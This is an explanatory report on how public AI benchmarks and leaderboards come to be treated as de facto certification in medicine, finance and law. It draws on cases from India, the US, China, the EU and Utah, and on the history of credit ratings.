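# Public AI leaderboards as quasi-certification in medicine, finance and law

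## Benchmarks, leaderboards, certificates and licences

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many well-known benchmarks test general knowledge, mathematics or coding. Sector benchmarks use tasks from one industry, such as medicine, finance or law, so their results interest the hospitals, banks and law firms that are deciding what to buy. Quasi-certification means treating a score or rank as if it were a certificate or licence, when it has no such legal force. Buyers, insurers and courts may treat a high rank this way, especially when a government backs the test.

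Suppose a hospital wants software that suggests possible diagnoses to its doctors, and two vendors bid. One tool runs on the model ranked first on a public medical leaderboard that the health ministry recommends, and the other runs on the model ranked fourth. Nobody on the purchasing committee knows how to test either tool, so the committee picks the one with the top-ranked model and cancels the trial it had planned on the hospital's wards. This breaks no rule and may turn out well, but the leaderboard doesn't cover this hospital's records, prompts, doctors or patients. Most leaderboards rank the model alone, whereas a deployed system is the model together with its prompts, tools, data, users and workflow at a particular site. Deployed safety is how often, and how badly, such a system contributes to harm in real use.

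### How a sector benchmark produces a rank

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a medical leaderboard around the work clinicians do. With 29 clinicians, they settled on 121 tasks in five categories, from clinical decision support to administration, and then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them. Seventeen of the benchmarks already existed, five reworked older datasets, and 13 were new, nearly all drawn from electronic health records. The team kept 14 of the datasets private, partly to protect patients and partly to prevent contamination, where a model can score well from memory because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them.

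For 22 of the 35 benchmarks, the answers are fixed in advance and software checks each response against them. The other 13 ask for free text, such as a clinical note, and a jury of three language models marks each response against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with human clinicians on 56 test cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The team takes this as support for using the jury in place of clinicians, but the sample was small and the plausible range for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. It may be more awkward that the clinicians agreed only moderately on what a good answer was, because any single mark for free text then rests on a disputed standard.

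HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, scores models' replies against rubrics written by physicians. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 262 physicians helped build its 5,000 realistic health conversations, each of which has its own rubric. The model under test replies to the user's last message, and another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The reply's score is the percentage of available points it earns.

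The last step turns many scores into one rank, and the choice of method can change the winner. A model's win-rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons, benchmark by benchmark, in which it beats its rivals, regardless of the margin. Suppose model A scores 81, 71 and 60 on three tests and model B scores 80, 70 and 80. A wins two of the three comparisons, but B has the higher average, 77 against 71. The two methods also produced different winners in MedHELM's 2025 results, which cover nine models that newer ones have since overtaken. DeepSeek R1 came first by win-rate, with 66% against 64% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but o3-mini came first by average score, with 0.77 against 0.75.

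An average also depends on the mix of tests. MedHELM has ten benchmarks for clinical decision support and five for administration, and the overall average counts every benchmark equally, so decision support counts twice as much as administration. This weighting suits a hospital buying a diagnostic aid better than one buying billing software. The nine models scored between 0.53 and 0.63 on administrative work and between 0.76 and 0.89 on communication with patients, a difference the overall average does not show.

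Ranks also don't show how close the models' scores are. Vals AI (2026) is a company that runs 42 benchmarks in law, finance, health care and other fields under the slogan "The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks". On 16 November 2026, the top three models on its main index were within one percentage point of each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top 15 models as little as three points apart on individual tests of tax, mortgage, corporate finance and legal work, a much narrower gap than a buyer would imagine from seeing only "first" and "fifteenth".

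A precise score is not necessarily a valid one. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its name says it measures, and predictive validity is how well its scores predict a later outcome, in this case deployed safety. An examination could measure medical knowledge very well and still predict little about harm on a ward. Bedi and colleagues note that by 2025 models were scoring around 99% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical examination questions, while only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for improving it, and a leaderboard that influences purchases gives every vendor on it a reason to raise its score.

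### Score, certificate and licence

A leaderboard covers little of the process of proving that a product meets a requirement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international ISO/IEC standard that sets the vocabulary for this process, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Running a benchmark fits that definition. For certification, somebody must also state a requirement, review the test results against it, decide whether the product meets it, and issue a statement to that effect. The certifying body must be independent of the maker and have no interest in the product as a user. A leaderboard usually has no stated requirement, so some model ranks first even if every model listed is unfit for the job.

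Here, certification means a statement by an accountable body that a product meets a stated standard. The body can withdraw that statement. A licence is legal permission required to sell a product or carry out an activity. Certification alone is weaker than many buyers assume. ISO/IEC note that the assurance it conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Certification gains the force of a licence when a legislature makes it a condition of sale.

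The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as originally adopted, requires manufacturers to assess a medical device before they sell it. Makers of most devices in the lowest risk class declare conformity themselves. For higher classes, the maker must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. According to a Council of the EU document, the maker must complete this step before putting the CE mark on the product. The notified body's certificate lasts at most five years and can be renewed only after a fresh assessment. If the maker stops meeting the requirements and doesn't correct the fault in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, give its reasons and enter the decision in a public database.

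| | Benchmark score | Certification | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Whoever runs the leaderboard: a university group, a company or a public body | A body independent of the maker | A public authority acting under a law |
| What the issuer examines | A model's answers to a fixed set of tasks | A product, against a stated standard | Whether the product or applicant meets the law's conditions |
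| Who answers for errors | Usually nobody, though the operator may correct the table | The certifier for its statement, the maker for the product | The authority for its decision, the holder for its conduct |
| How long it lasts | No fixed term; it dates as new models and new versions of the test appear | A stated term, at most five years at a time under the 2017 EU device law | Whatever term the law sets |
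| How it ends | The operator removes the entry, and buyers may carry on as before | The certifier suspends or withdraws it | The authority revokes it, and further sale or practice becomes unlawful |

The rows on duration and ending matter most after something goes wrong. European certificates draw directly on post-market monitoring, which means tracking a product's failures after release, with power to correct or withdraw the product. COCIR's *Re-certification under MDR IVDR FAQs* (2025), a guide from an industry association, explains that a maker must file for re-certification after five years even if the product has hardly changed, and that the review focuses on changes and on experience since the product went on sale. A benchmark score has no such link to events after release, so if the hospital's new tool misses a run of sepsis cases, the model behind it keeps its leaderboard position.

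Stanford HAI describes a 2025 proposal to bring AI tests closer to certification. This "certificate-grade" evaluation would use supervised testing in secure environments, fresh questions and delayed publication of results. These measures would make cheating harder and scores more trustworthy, but they would not by themselves set a standard to meet or create a body with the power to take a product off the market.

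### Who authorises AI in medicine, finance and law

In medicine the gatekeeper is the device regulator, but many tools never reach the gate. The US Food and Drug Administration set out where the line runs in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026. Software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

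- it does not process medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions and does not address patients directly;
- it lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Small differences in design can determine whether the FDA enforces device requirements against a product. The agency does not intend to enforce them against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to question the advice. The FDA is similarly lenient towards software that proposes diagnoses from symptoms,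 vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's note on the version the agency had issued earlier that January, concluded that more products could now go on sale without the FDA reviewing them first.

The hospital's diagnostic aid could well be one of them. If so, its committee would have no regulator's decision to consult, and the leaderboard might be the only outside assessment available. Quasi-certification has the most room to grow in cases like this, where there is no official certification.

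The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other federal agencies, makes each bank responsible for managing the risks of its models, including those it buys. Sound practice under the guidance includes validating a vendor's product and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The agencies also note that similar models may pose different risks at different banks, which is a reason to distrust any single ranking. But they excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act as well as answer) from the guidance because the technology is changing so fast. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also stresses that the guidance contains no enforceable standards.

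Supervisors have since begun to fill that gap with material for their own examiners. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". Its examiners may give more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions and risk tiers for AI. In both cases, the bank itself has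 to examine the model.

Legal work is also licensed, but the licence belongs to the lawyer rather than the software. Lawyers owe their clients competence and confidentiality and owe the courts candour, whether a draft comes from a junior colleague, a search engine or the top model on a leaderboard. A lawyer who files an invented citation is responsible for it, however highly the software ranked. People without a lawyer lack this protection. Vals AI also runs a benchmark of how well AI helps such people with legal problems, and they have no professional to check the answer or take responsibility for it.

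### Three tests for quasi-certification

Many buyers consult rankings without mistaking them for permission, so the definition of "quasi-certification" needs limits. A score counts as quasi-certification when it meets all three of these tests.

1. **A public body lends its authority.** Official backing is any act by which a public body builds, funds, recommends or refers to a benchmark. It can be as substantial as India's BODH, a benchmarking platform for health AI that, as Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026) reports, a technical institute developed with the National Health Authority, or as slight as a line in a purchasing guide. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy uses the term "regulatory licence" for the market value that a private rating gains because rules refer to it. Despite the name, it is not a licence in the sense above.

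2. **Buyers treat the score as necessary or sufficient.** It is necessary if a tender shuts out products below a certain rank, and sufficient if a good rank replaces the buyer's own checks. Evidence for this has to come from what buyers do: their tender documents, their contracts and the trials they run or skip. A ministry's enthusiasm for a benchmark does not establish it.

3. **No legal duty or power of withdrawal stands behind the score.** Nobody has a legal duty to keep the score true of the product on sale, and nobody can use it to force a failing product out of service. An operator who can delete a row from a table does not have that power.

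The hospital's purchase meets all three tests. The ministry recommended the leaderboard, the committee let the rank replace its own trial, and neither the ministry nor the leaderboard's operator could recall the tool by changing the ranking. If the committee had used the leaderboard only to draw up a shortlist and then run its trial, the purchase would have failed the second test. Without the ministry's recommendation, the committee would have trusted a private ranking, which may be just as unwise but does not draw on public authority. A notified body's certificate fails the third test because the body can withdraw it, and the maker then loses the right to sell.

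## How official backing turns a score into a signal of permission

In the hospital example, the health ministry only recommended a leaderboard. The purchasing committee turned that recommendation into a reason to cancel its trial. The path from official backing to a refused product has four steps:

1. A public body builds, funds or recommends a benchmark.
2. That body, or its government, makes clear that the benchmark has no legal force.
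3. Buyers copy the benchmark into tenders and vendor questionnaires anyway.
4. Buyers turn away products that have no score, whatever the reason for the gap.

A disclaimer limits only what the government can enforce. Hospitals and banks can still demand any score they like from a supplier, so the second step does little to prevent the third. Public documents confirm the first two steps for India's BODH platform and for a new US test of AI models' cyber abilities. The last two steps are still predictions in both countries, but what happened with credit ratings after regulators wrote them into rules shows that such steps can occur.

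### How BODH tests models without releasing patient data

India's health minister launched BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, at a summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026. It came from a 2024 agreement between IIT Kanpur, a public technical institute, and the National Health Authority, which runs the country's digital health network and its public hospital insurance scheme. Ang reported in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that the institute was to build "publicly verifiable performance benchmarks" from data on that network. The plan also included a database protected against statistical dredging, the practice of running many analyses until one happens to look good.

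Publishing patient records as a test would breach privacy and risk contamination, so BODH has a federated design, in which the records stay where they are. In a typical federated test, the platform runs a developer's model on a computer at the hospital or laboratory that holds the records. Software there compares the model's output with a reference answer, such as a doctor's recorded diagnosis, and sends back only the score. Pooling scores from many sites covers more kinds of patients than one hospital could.

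IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH*, a policy note from an Indian research institute, adds that the records are anonymised. IIT Kanpur has also planned a similar platform for the state of Uttar Pradesh. It would let a company have its proprietary model tested on someone else's proprietary data, with each side revealing almost nothing to the other. IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* calls this method "near zero-knowledge validation". The public would see the resulting benchmark.

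BODH's second use complicates its first. According to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*, developers can also train models at the sites that hold the data and take away only the weights, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. For testing, the platform relies on central private test sets, which its builders present as the answer to a "trilemma" between coverage, openness and reliability. A hidden test set does help with reliability, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it, unlike with the publicly verifiable benchmarks of 2024.

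Training and testing on one platform can also inflate scores. A model trained on chest X-rays from ten hospitals and tested on X-rays from the same ten may do well partly because it has learned patterns specific to their scanners, forms and mix of patients, and it may do worse at an eleventh. The remedy is to test only on hospitals kept out of training, but the government hasn't explained in its descriptions of BODH whether the platform does this. IMPRI raises a related concern that, because digital records cover some regions and groups much better than others, a test built from them could underrepresent the patients whom India's health system already serves worst.

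Millennium Post also reports that Nisheeth Srivastava, who guided BODH's development at IIT Kanpur, expects it to replace randomised controlled trials as the default outside audit for health AI, in India and worldwide. A randomised trial assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without a tool and compares what happens to them. A test on stored records compares a model's answers with answers that already exist. Such a test can cheaply reveal that a model misses tuberculosis on X-rays, which makes it a good way to reject weak models before a trial, but it can't reveal whether nurses ignore the tool's alerts or whether a doctor stops looking once the tool has reported a clear scan. A hospital that took Srivastava's forecast as advice would skip the trial, as the committee in the example did.

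### What SAHI says about standards, and what it leaves blank

The minister launched BODH together with the *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), known as SAHI, a policy document written by a committee appointed by the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare. The committee wants India to develop measures of safety, bias, interoperability and fit with public health priorities. In a passage that reads very much like a licensing rule, it writes that compliance "should determine whether AI applications are permitted to enter or continue operating" in healthcare systems. It also wants compliance with established standards to guide decisions on liability.

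The rest of the document greatly weakens that passage, which on its own describes a check on entry backed by a power of removal. The committee describes SAHI as "a guiding and enabling framework rather than a prescriptive or centralised mandate", and the government's own explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), calls it "recommendatory". Health is largely a matter for India's states, and each state can choose whether to adopt the 32 recommendations. The measures meant to decide entry also did not exist when SAHI came out, since the committee was asking for somebody to develop them.

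SAHI recommends evaluation frameworks, testbeds and real-world validation, and defines "benchmarking" in its glossary, but it doesn't name BODH either, even though the platform was launched on the same day. The two projects are nonetheless closely linked through Sunil Kumar Barnwal, who chaired the SAHI committee and is also chief executive of the National Health Authority, IIT Kanpur's partner in BODH.

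Buyers have an official strategy in which compliance with standards decides entry, no list of those standards, and one official testing platform. They can easily assume that doing well on the platform counts as compliance, and the government's publicity encourages this. In its March explainer, the Press Information Bureau gives BODH a "critical role" in ensuring that clinicians' tools are safe before deployment. NDTV (2026) went further and reported that the minister had launched SAHI and BODH "to regulate AI use in healthcare". It also misnamed SAHI the "Secure AI for Health Initiative". A hospital manager who knew the two projects only from the news could reasonably believe that India had begun to license medical AI through BODH.

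SAHI largely contradicts the idea that a test score is permission to use a tool. It says that AI adoption "cannot be treated as a one-time approval or deployment event". For high-risk tools, it calls for prospective trials in the settings where people will use them, separate results for different groups of patients, and monitoring after release that can lead to re-validation or withdrawal. A BODH score could supply only part of that evidence. The danger is that the score will be much easier to copy into a tender than the other requirements.

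Some of these tools do need legal permission in India, through a process separate from both projects. The national drug regulator oversees medical devices, including software that counts as a device. In October 2025 it published draft guidance that sorts such software into four risk classes, A to D, with AI for cancer detection in the highest, according to IMPRI. IMPRI finds that the guidance and SAHI still run in parallel, and it is unclear how they fit together for AI tools. A product could therefore meet the device rules and have no BODH score, or score well on BODH without permission to be sold as a device.

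### From the launch to the tender

By the middle of 2026 BODH had official backing but no public leaderboard, which is the strongest reason to doubt that Indian buyers were already relying on it. In May, three months after the launch, Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) reported that the authority was still developing the platform with IIT Kanpur. The Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026), a long government account of the digital health programme published in July, describes BODH only as a place to train models. It contains no ranking and no count of tools that BODH has tested. IMPRI also notes that nobody has published the number of tools validated through the platform.

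The closest thing to a public ranking was a five-day hackathon that IIT Kanpur held on its health AI platform in January 2026, before the launch. It drew 374 registrations, and Barnwal, the head of the National Health Authority, presented the awards. A winning developer could advertise the prize in a sales brochure, next to a photograph of Barnwal. But a prize for five days' work is weak evidence of how a product would perform in hospitals across the country.

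There are better reasons to expect that buyers will use BODH scores once they exist. Barnwal said in May that the platform would help policymakers, healthcare providers and citizens judge whether AI tools suit Indian conditions, so he was inviting buyers and users to consult the results. The SAHI committee wants a single framework to align certification, monitoring, cybersecurity and procurement, and it asks the government to rewrite its purchasing rules around intended outcomes and safety. IMPRI expects SAHI may shape what the government buys. An official drafting the new purchasing rules would need some measure of safety, and a BODH score would be the obvious candidate.

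The National Health Authority could also require BODH results from its own suppliers. Its insurance scheme handles nearly 40,000 claims a day across more than 1,900 treatment packages, and Rediff reports that officials want AI to take on more of that work. With that requirement, the authority would both back the test and rely on it. Companies that wanted its business would have to get a score, and other insurers could copy the requirement into their own contracts without checking whether a test suited to the authority's claims suited theirs.

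Smaller buyers have a different motive. The SAHI committee acknowledges that states and districts vary in their capacity to assess AI, and proposes specialist units in health departments to choose and oversee tools. Until such units exist, a district hospital may have nobody who can write its own test. An official score would be easy to put in a tender and to defend to an auditor. It might also be an improvement for the many hospitals whose alternative is the vendor's brochure. It would be sensible for hospitals to ask for both a BODH result and a local trial in their tenders.

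None of this has been documented yet. The government's accounts of BODH mention no tender, contract or hospital that requires a score, and AI tools have spread through the public health system without a score. According to the SAHI committee, health workers had already used Cough Against TB, which screens for tuberculosis, on more than 160,000 people before BODH began. When contracts for tools like this come up for renewal, the terms will show whether the tools need a BODH score to stay in use.

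The July account also describes the requirements for connecting an app to the national health network. The developer must test the app in a sandbox, a simulated copy of the system, and the app must pass a security audit. An app that fails stays off the network, but the government states no such consequence for a poor BODH score or for having no score. The audit concerns how an app handles patient data, so buyers could also mistakenly take "approved for the national network" to mean that somebody has checked the app's medical advice.

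### When a missing score becomes a reason to refuse

A ranking can count against products it leaves out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (August 2026) assessed India's home-grown foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build more specialised products. Of the 12 organisations it looked at, all selected by the government for support, ten had no usable scores because they had either not released a model or not published standard results in the areas the study covered. The study left proprietary models without published results out of its comparison and acknowledges that unscored models are "invisible to this methodology".

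An empty row like this isn't evidence that a model is bad. One of the ten, Gnani AI, had published a result on a well-known benchmark, but for a skill the study didn't assess. Other models may have been unfinished. Yet the study argues that disclosure of benchmark results should count in evaluations of publicly funded AI programmes. That is a fair demand of companies that take public money, but it means a company that publishes nothing could now lose marks, and perhaps funding, rather than just being missing from a table.

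The study concerns funding and comparison, and it doesn't report any buyer rejecting a product. A hospital could go further than the study's argument supports by rejecting tools that lack a score. A funder is entitled to know how its money was spent, but a hospital needs to know whether a tool works on its wards. A tool for a rare disease might lack a score because no participating hospital has enough records to test it. Rejecting it for that reason would penalize the developer for a gap in the benchmark.

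### A classified benchmark in the United States

The second case shows how a test with no public scores might still become a mark of approval. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3(a) requires several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models meet the threshold.

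Section 3(b) adds a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

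The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the benchmark and the framework. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for sharing them with the hospitals and banks that might buy the models.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Lawyers and reporters have nevertheless disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement is. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, though the rest of the system is voluntary. That seems right about the benchmark, since the order doesn't require a developer's consent for the NSA's assessment.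 But the order doesn't require developers to hand over unreleased models, and it sets no penalty for refusing.

Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A&O Shearman (2026), another firm, points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A buyer who wants to know what the label means can inspect little of a classified test run by an intelligence agency, and could mistake a partner's place on an unexplained list for a reward for safety.

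Some developers may change their behaviour even though no law requires it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the classified test and to consider allowing for the government's 30 days in their release schedules. The firm also thinks the framework could be a basis for more substantial federal oversight. If most large developers followed this advice, buyers might come to see participation as normal and ask why a company had stayed out.

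Banks could plausibly misread the test this way. Section 2 of the order names community banks and rural hospitals among the critical infrastructure operators that should get help accessing cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small bank might therefore first hear of a "covered frontier model" as something the government wants it to have. In its next vendor questionnaire, the bank could ask whether a model has been through the federal test. A vendor could truthfully answer yes, and the bank would have no way to look up the result. Because the federal guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, a bank that wants an official measure of these models has few other options.

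Such a bank would have the label's meaning backwards. The benchmark measures a model's cyber abilities, and a model becomes "covered" when those are strong enough to need special handling. The label doesn't show whether the model gives sound answers on mortgages or protects customers' data. A model below the threshold hasn't passed a safety test either, since it may just be worse at hacking. So far this misreading is a prediction, and the order is not evidence that any bank has misread the label this way.

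### China, the European Union and Utah

China helps to mark the limits of quasi-certification, because a benchmark score there is part of a real pass-or-fail requirement. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and commercial misconduct, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs two further sets of questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

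The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so it is formally as optional as SAHI. The standard has force because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services that can influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The standard sets out what that assessment should contain, and regulators can order a service to stop, so a provider that ignores the pass rates risks losing access to the market. SAHI would work in a similar way if an Indian law or purchasing rule made its standards a condition of use. But passing the Chinese test mainly shows that a service controls its content, and a hospital would be wrong to take the resulting permission as evidence that the service gives good medical advice.

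In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a technical interpretation of the EU's AI Act. They translated the law's broad principles into technical requirements, matched these with existing benchmarks, and tested 12 language models, finding weaknesses in areas such as robustness and fairness. The European Commission publicly welcomed the project as a first step in turning the law into technical requirements, but did not adopt it as an official compliance tool. Under the Act, a developer gains a presumption of conformity by following harmonised European standards, and a high COMPL-AI score creates no such presumption.

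Even so, a welcome from the Commission is useful to a vendor. A table of scores arranged under the headings of an EU law looks much more official than an ordinary leaderboard, and a buyer outside Europe may not know that the law sets out a different route to compliance. The Commission's statement doesn't show whether any buyer has treated a COMPL-AI score as proof of compliance.

In January 2026, Utah allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to let its AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. As part of its case, the company had given state regulators its own comparison covering 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan 99.2% of the time. The state also required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI could handle that class alone.

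The 99.2% measures agreement with doctors in urgent care, but Utah permitted the system to renew prescriptions. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal requires deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. That decision can depend on a missed blood test, a new pregnancy or another medicine prescribed since. The figure also doesn't measure patient outcomes. The review of early renewals was the more useful safeguard because it tested the deployed system on the task it would perform. Utah could end the arrangement if things went wrong, but a buyer in another state could still cite Utah's approval, or the 99.2%, in place of a trial.

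### The three tests applied to the five cases

The table applies the three tests for quasi-certification to each case.

| Case | Does a public body lend its authority to the score? | Do buyers treat the score as necessary or sufficient? | Does the score lack legal force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: BODH | Yes. A public institute and the National Health Authority built the platform | Not shown. Official accounts up to July 2026 give no public scores to rely on | Yes. SAHI is recommendatory, and device law is separate | Possible quasi-certification, if buyers start to require scores |
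| United States: Executive Order 14409 | Yes. The president ordered the test and the NSA's director applies the threshold | Not shown. Reliance by banks is a prediction | Yes. Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a licence | Possible quasi-certification, through the label and not a public rank |
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes. It is a national standard | Pass rates matter to regulators whatever buyers think | No. Filing rules and the power to stop a service stand behind it | Part of a real gate |
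| European Union: COMPL-AI | Weakly. The Commission welcomed it but did not adopt it | Not shown | Yes. A score creates no presumption of conformity | Possible quasi-certification, with the thinnest official backing |
| Utah: Doctronic | Only indirectly. The state approved the service, not the company's comparison | Not shown for buyers. The state considered the score alongside other safeguards | The score does, but the state's permission does not | Real permission, supported partly by a company's own score |

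No case meets all three tests on this evidence. The result for India, the United States and COMPL-AI depends on the middle column, and a single tender could change any of those rows. For example, if an Indian state refused every diagnostic tool without a BODH score, BODH would become quasi-certification in that state, even if SAHI remained a recommendation. If Parliament then made the score a legal condition of sale and gave a regulator the power to withdraw it, BODH would join the same category as the Chinese standard.

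## Two precedents in credit ratings and face recognition

A credit rating is a private company's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The top grade is AAA, and bonds in the four highest grades, down to BBB, count as "investment grade". Government rules that referred to ratings gave them much of their power. Face recognition rankings, by contrast, come from a US government laboratory. The laboratory does not endorse any product, but vendors and at least one state have used its rankings as a mark of approval.

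### How a rating became a permit

US bank regulators began relying on credit ratings in the 1930s. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency let national banks value bonds rated BBB or higher at cost but made them write down lower-rated ones. A 1936 ruling barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of the term. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy, 1999) reports that more than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test.

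Bankers objected that the government had handed its judgement to private firms. Three months later the Comptroller told a bankers' convention that he had no intention of delegating responsibility to the rating services, and that each bank's directors still had to judge its investments. The speech changed little, because the ruling still referred to the rating manuals. By 1938 bond dealers generally knew that banks almost never bought bonds rated below BBB.

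The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended this approach in the 1970s. Brokers must hold capital in case their securities lose value, and the SEC tied the required amount to the securities' ratings. Only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" counted. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) dates this category to 1975. The SEC later used it in rules for money market funds, and other regulators used it in rules for banks, insurers and pensions. The economist Lawrence White describes the category as a barrier to new competitors. At the end of 2000, it included only Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

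In Partnoy's argument about regulatory licences, a rating agency sells only information until a rule refers to its grades, and then it also sells permission. When it sells only information, customers leave if its grades prove unreliable. Partnoy imagines a private meat inspector that shoppers trust because its grades are accurate. The government then allows people to buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved inspector. The inspector can now pass fattier meat at little risk, since shoppers need the seal whatever they think of it. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, made the same complaint about his own industry in 1995, saying issuers were paying for "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government".

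The history of money market funds supports the argument. In 1991 the SEC barred these funds from holding more than 5% of their assets in second-tier commercial paper, short-term company debt with a good but not top rating. Partnoy cites a study by the Federal Reserve economists Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, who found that the funds' holdings of this debt fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million in December 1991. Its issuers also had to pay more to borrow. A recession and a run of defaults had also frightened investors, so the rule can't explain the whole fall.

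Soroushian describes a cleaner test by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan. When the agency DBRS gained recognised status in 2003, bonds rose in value if DBRS had rated them higher than its rivals had and the better rating eased a regulatory requirement. Investors already had the DBRS ratings, but could now use them to meet the requirement.

Partnoy's further claim, that ratings contain little or no information, is harder to accept. Partnoy cites, in footnotes, a study covering 1900 to 1943 in which 10% of bonds with Moody's top rating defaulted, compared with more than 40% of those rated Ba, just below investment grade. A rating can be informative even if people pay for it partly for the permission it carries. But income from that permission may give the agency less reason to keep its ratings accurate.

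### Ratings shopping and the mortgage crash

The companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. This gives an agency a reason to be generous, but ratings can drift upwards even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* models an issuer that sees several ratings and discloses only the best.

Suppose three agencies assess a bond that deserves 70 out of 100, and the issuer publishes only the highest score. If the bond is simple, the agencies might score it 69, 70 and 71, so the published score is one point too high. If it is complex, they might score it 60, 70 and 80, so the published score is ten points too high, although the agencies are still right on average. More competition between agencies makes this worse because the issuer has more scores to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors commission the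 ratings would reduce the bias but could also destroy the market for the information.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) adds the agency's own incentive to understate risk to win business. In its model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. When issuers can shop for ratings, two competing agencies can also serve investors worse than a single agency would. The paper proposes that issuers pay before they see a rating and that every rating become public, so that an issuer could not refuse to pay for a bad rating or hide it.

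Mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis were complex enough for issuers to benefit from shopping for ratings. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The top layer was paid first, so it could earn an AAA rating even when the borrowers were risky. Senator Levin, who led an investigation of the rating agencies, reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) that the three largest had doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products.

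The ratings then failed on a large scale. By April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 that were backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), and 91% of those issued in 2007. A downgrade to junk is a revised forecast of risk, not a default, but AAA investments had historically had an expected loss of less than 0.05%.

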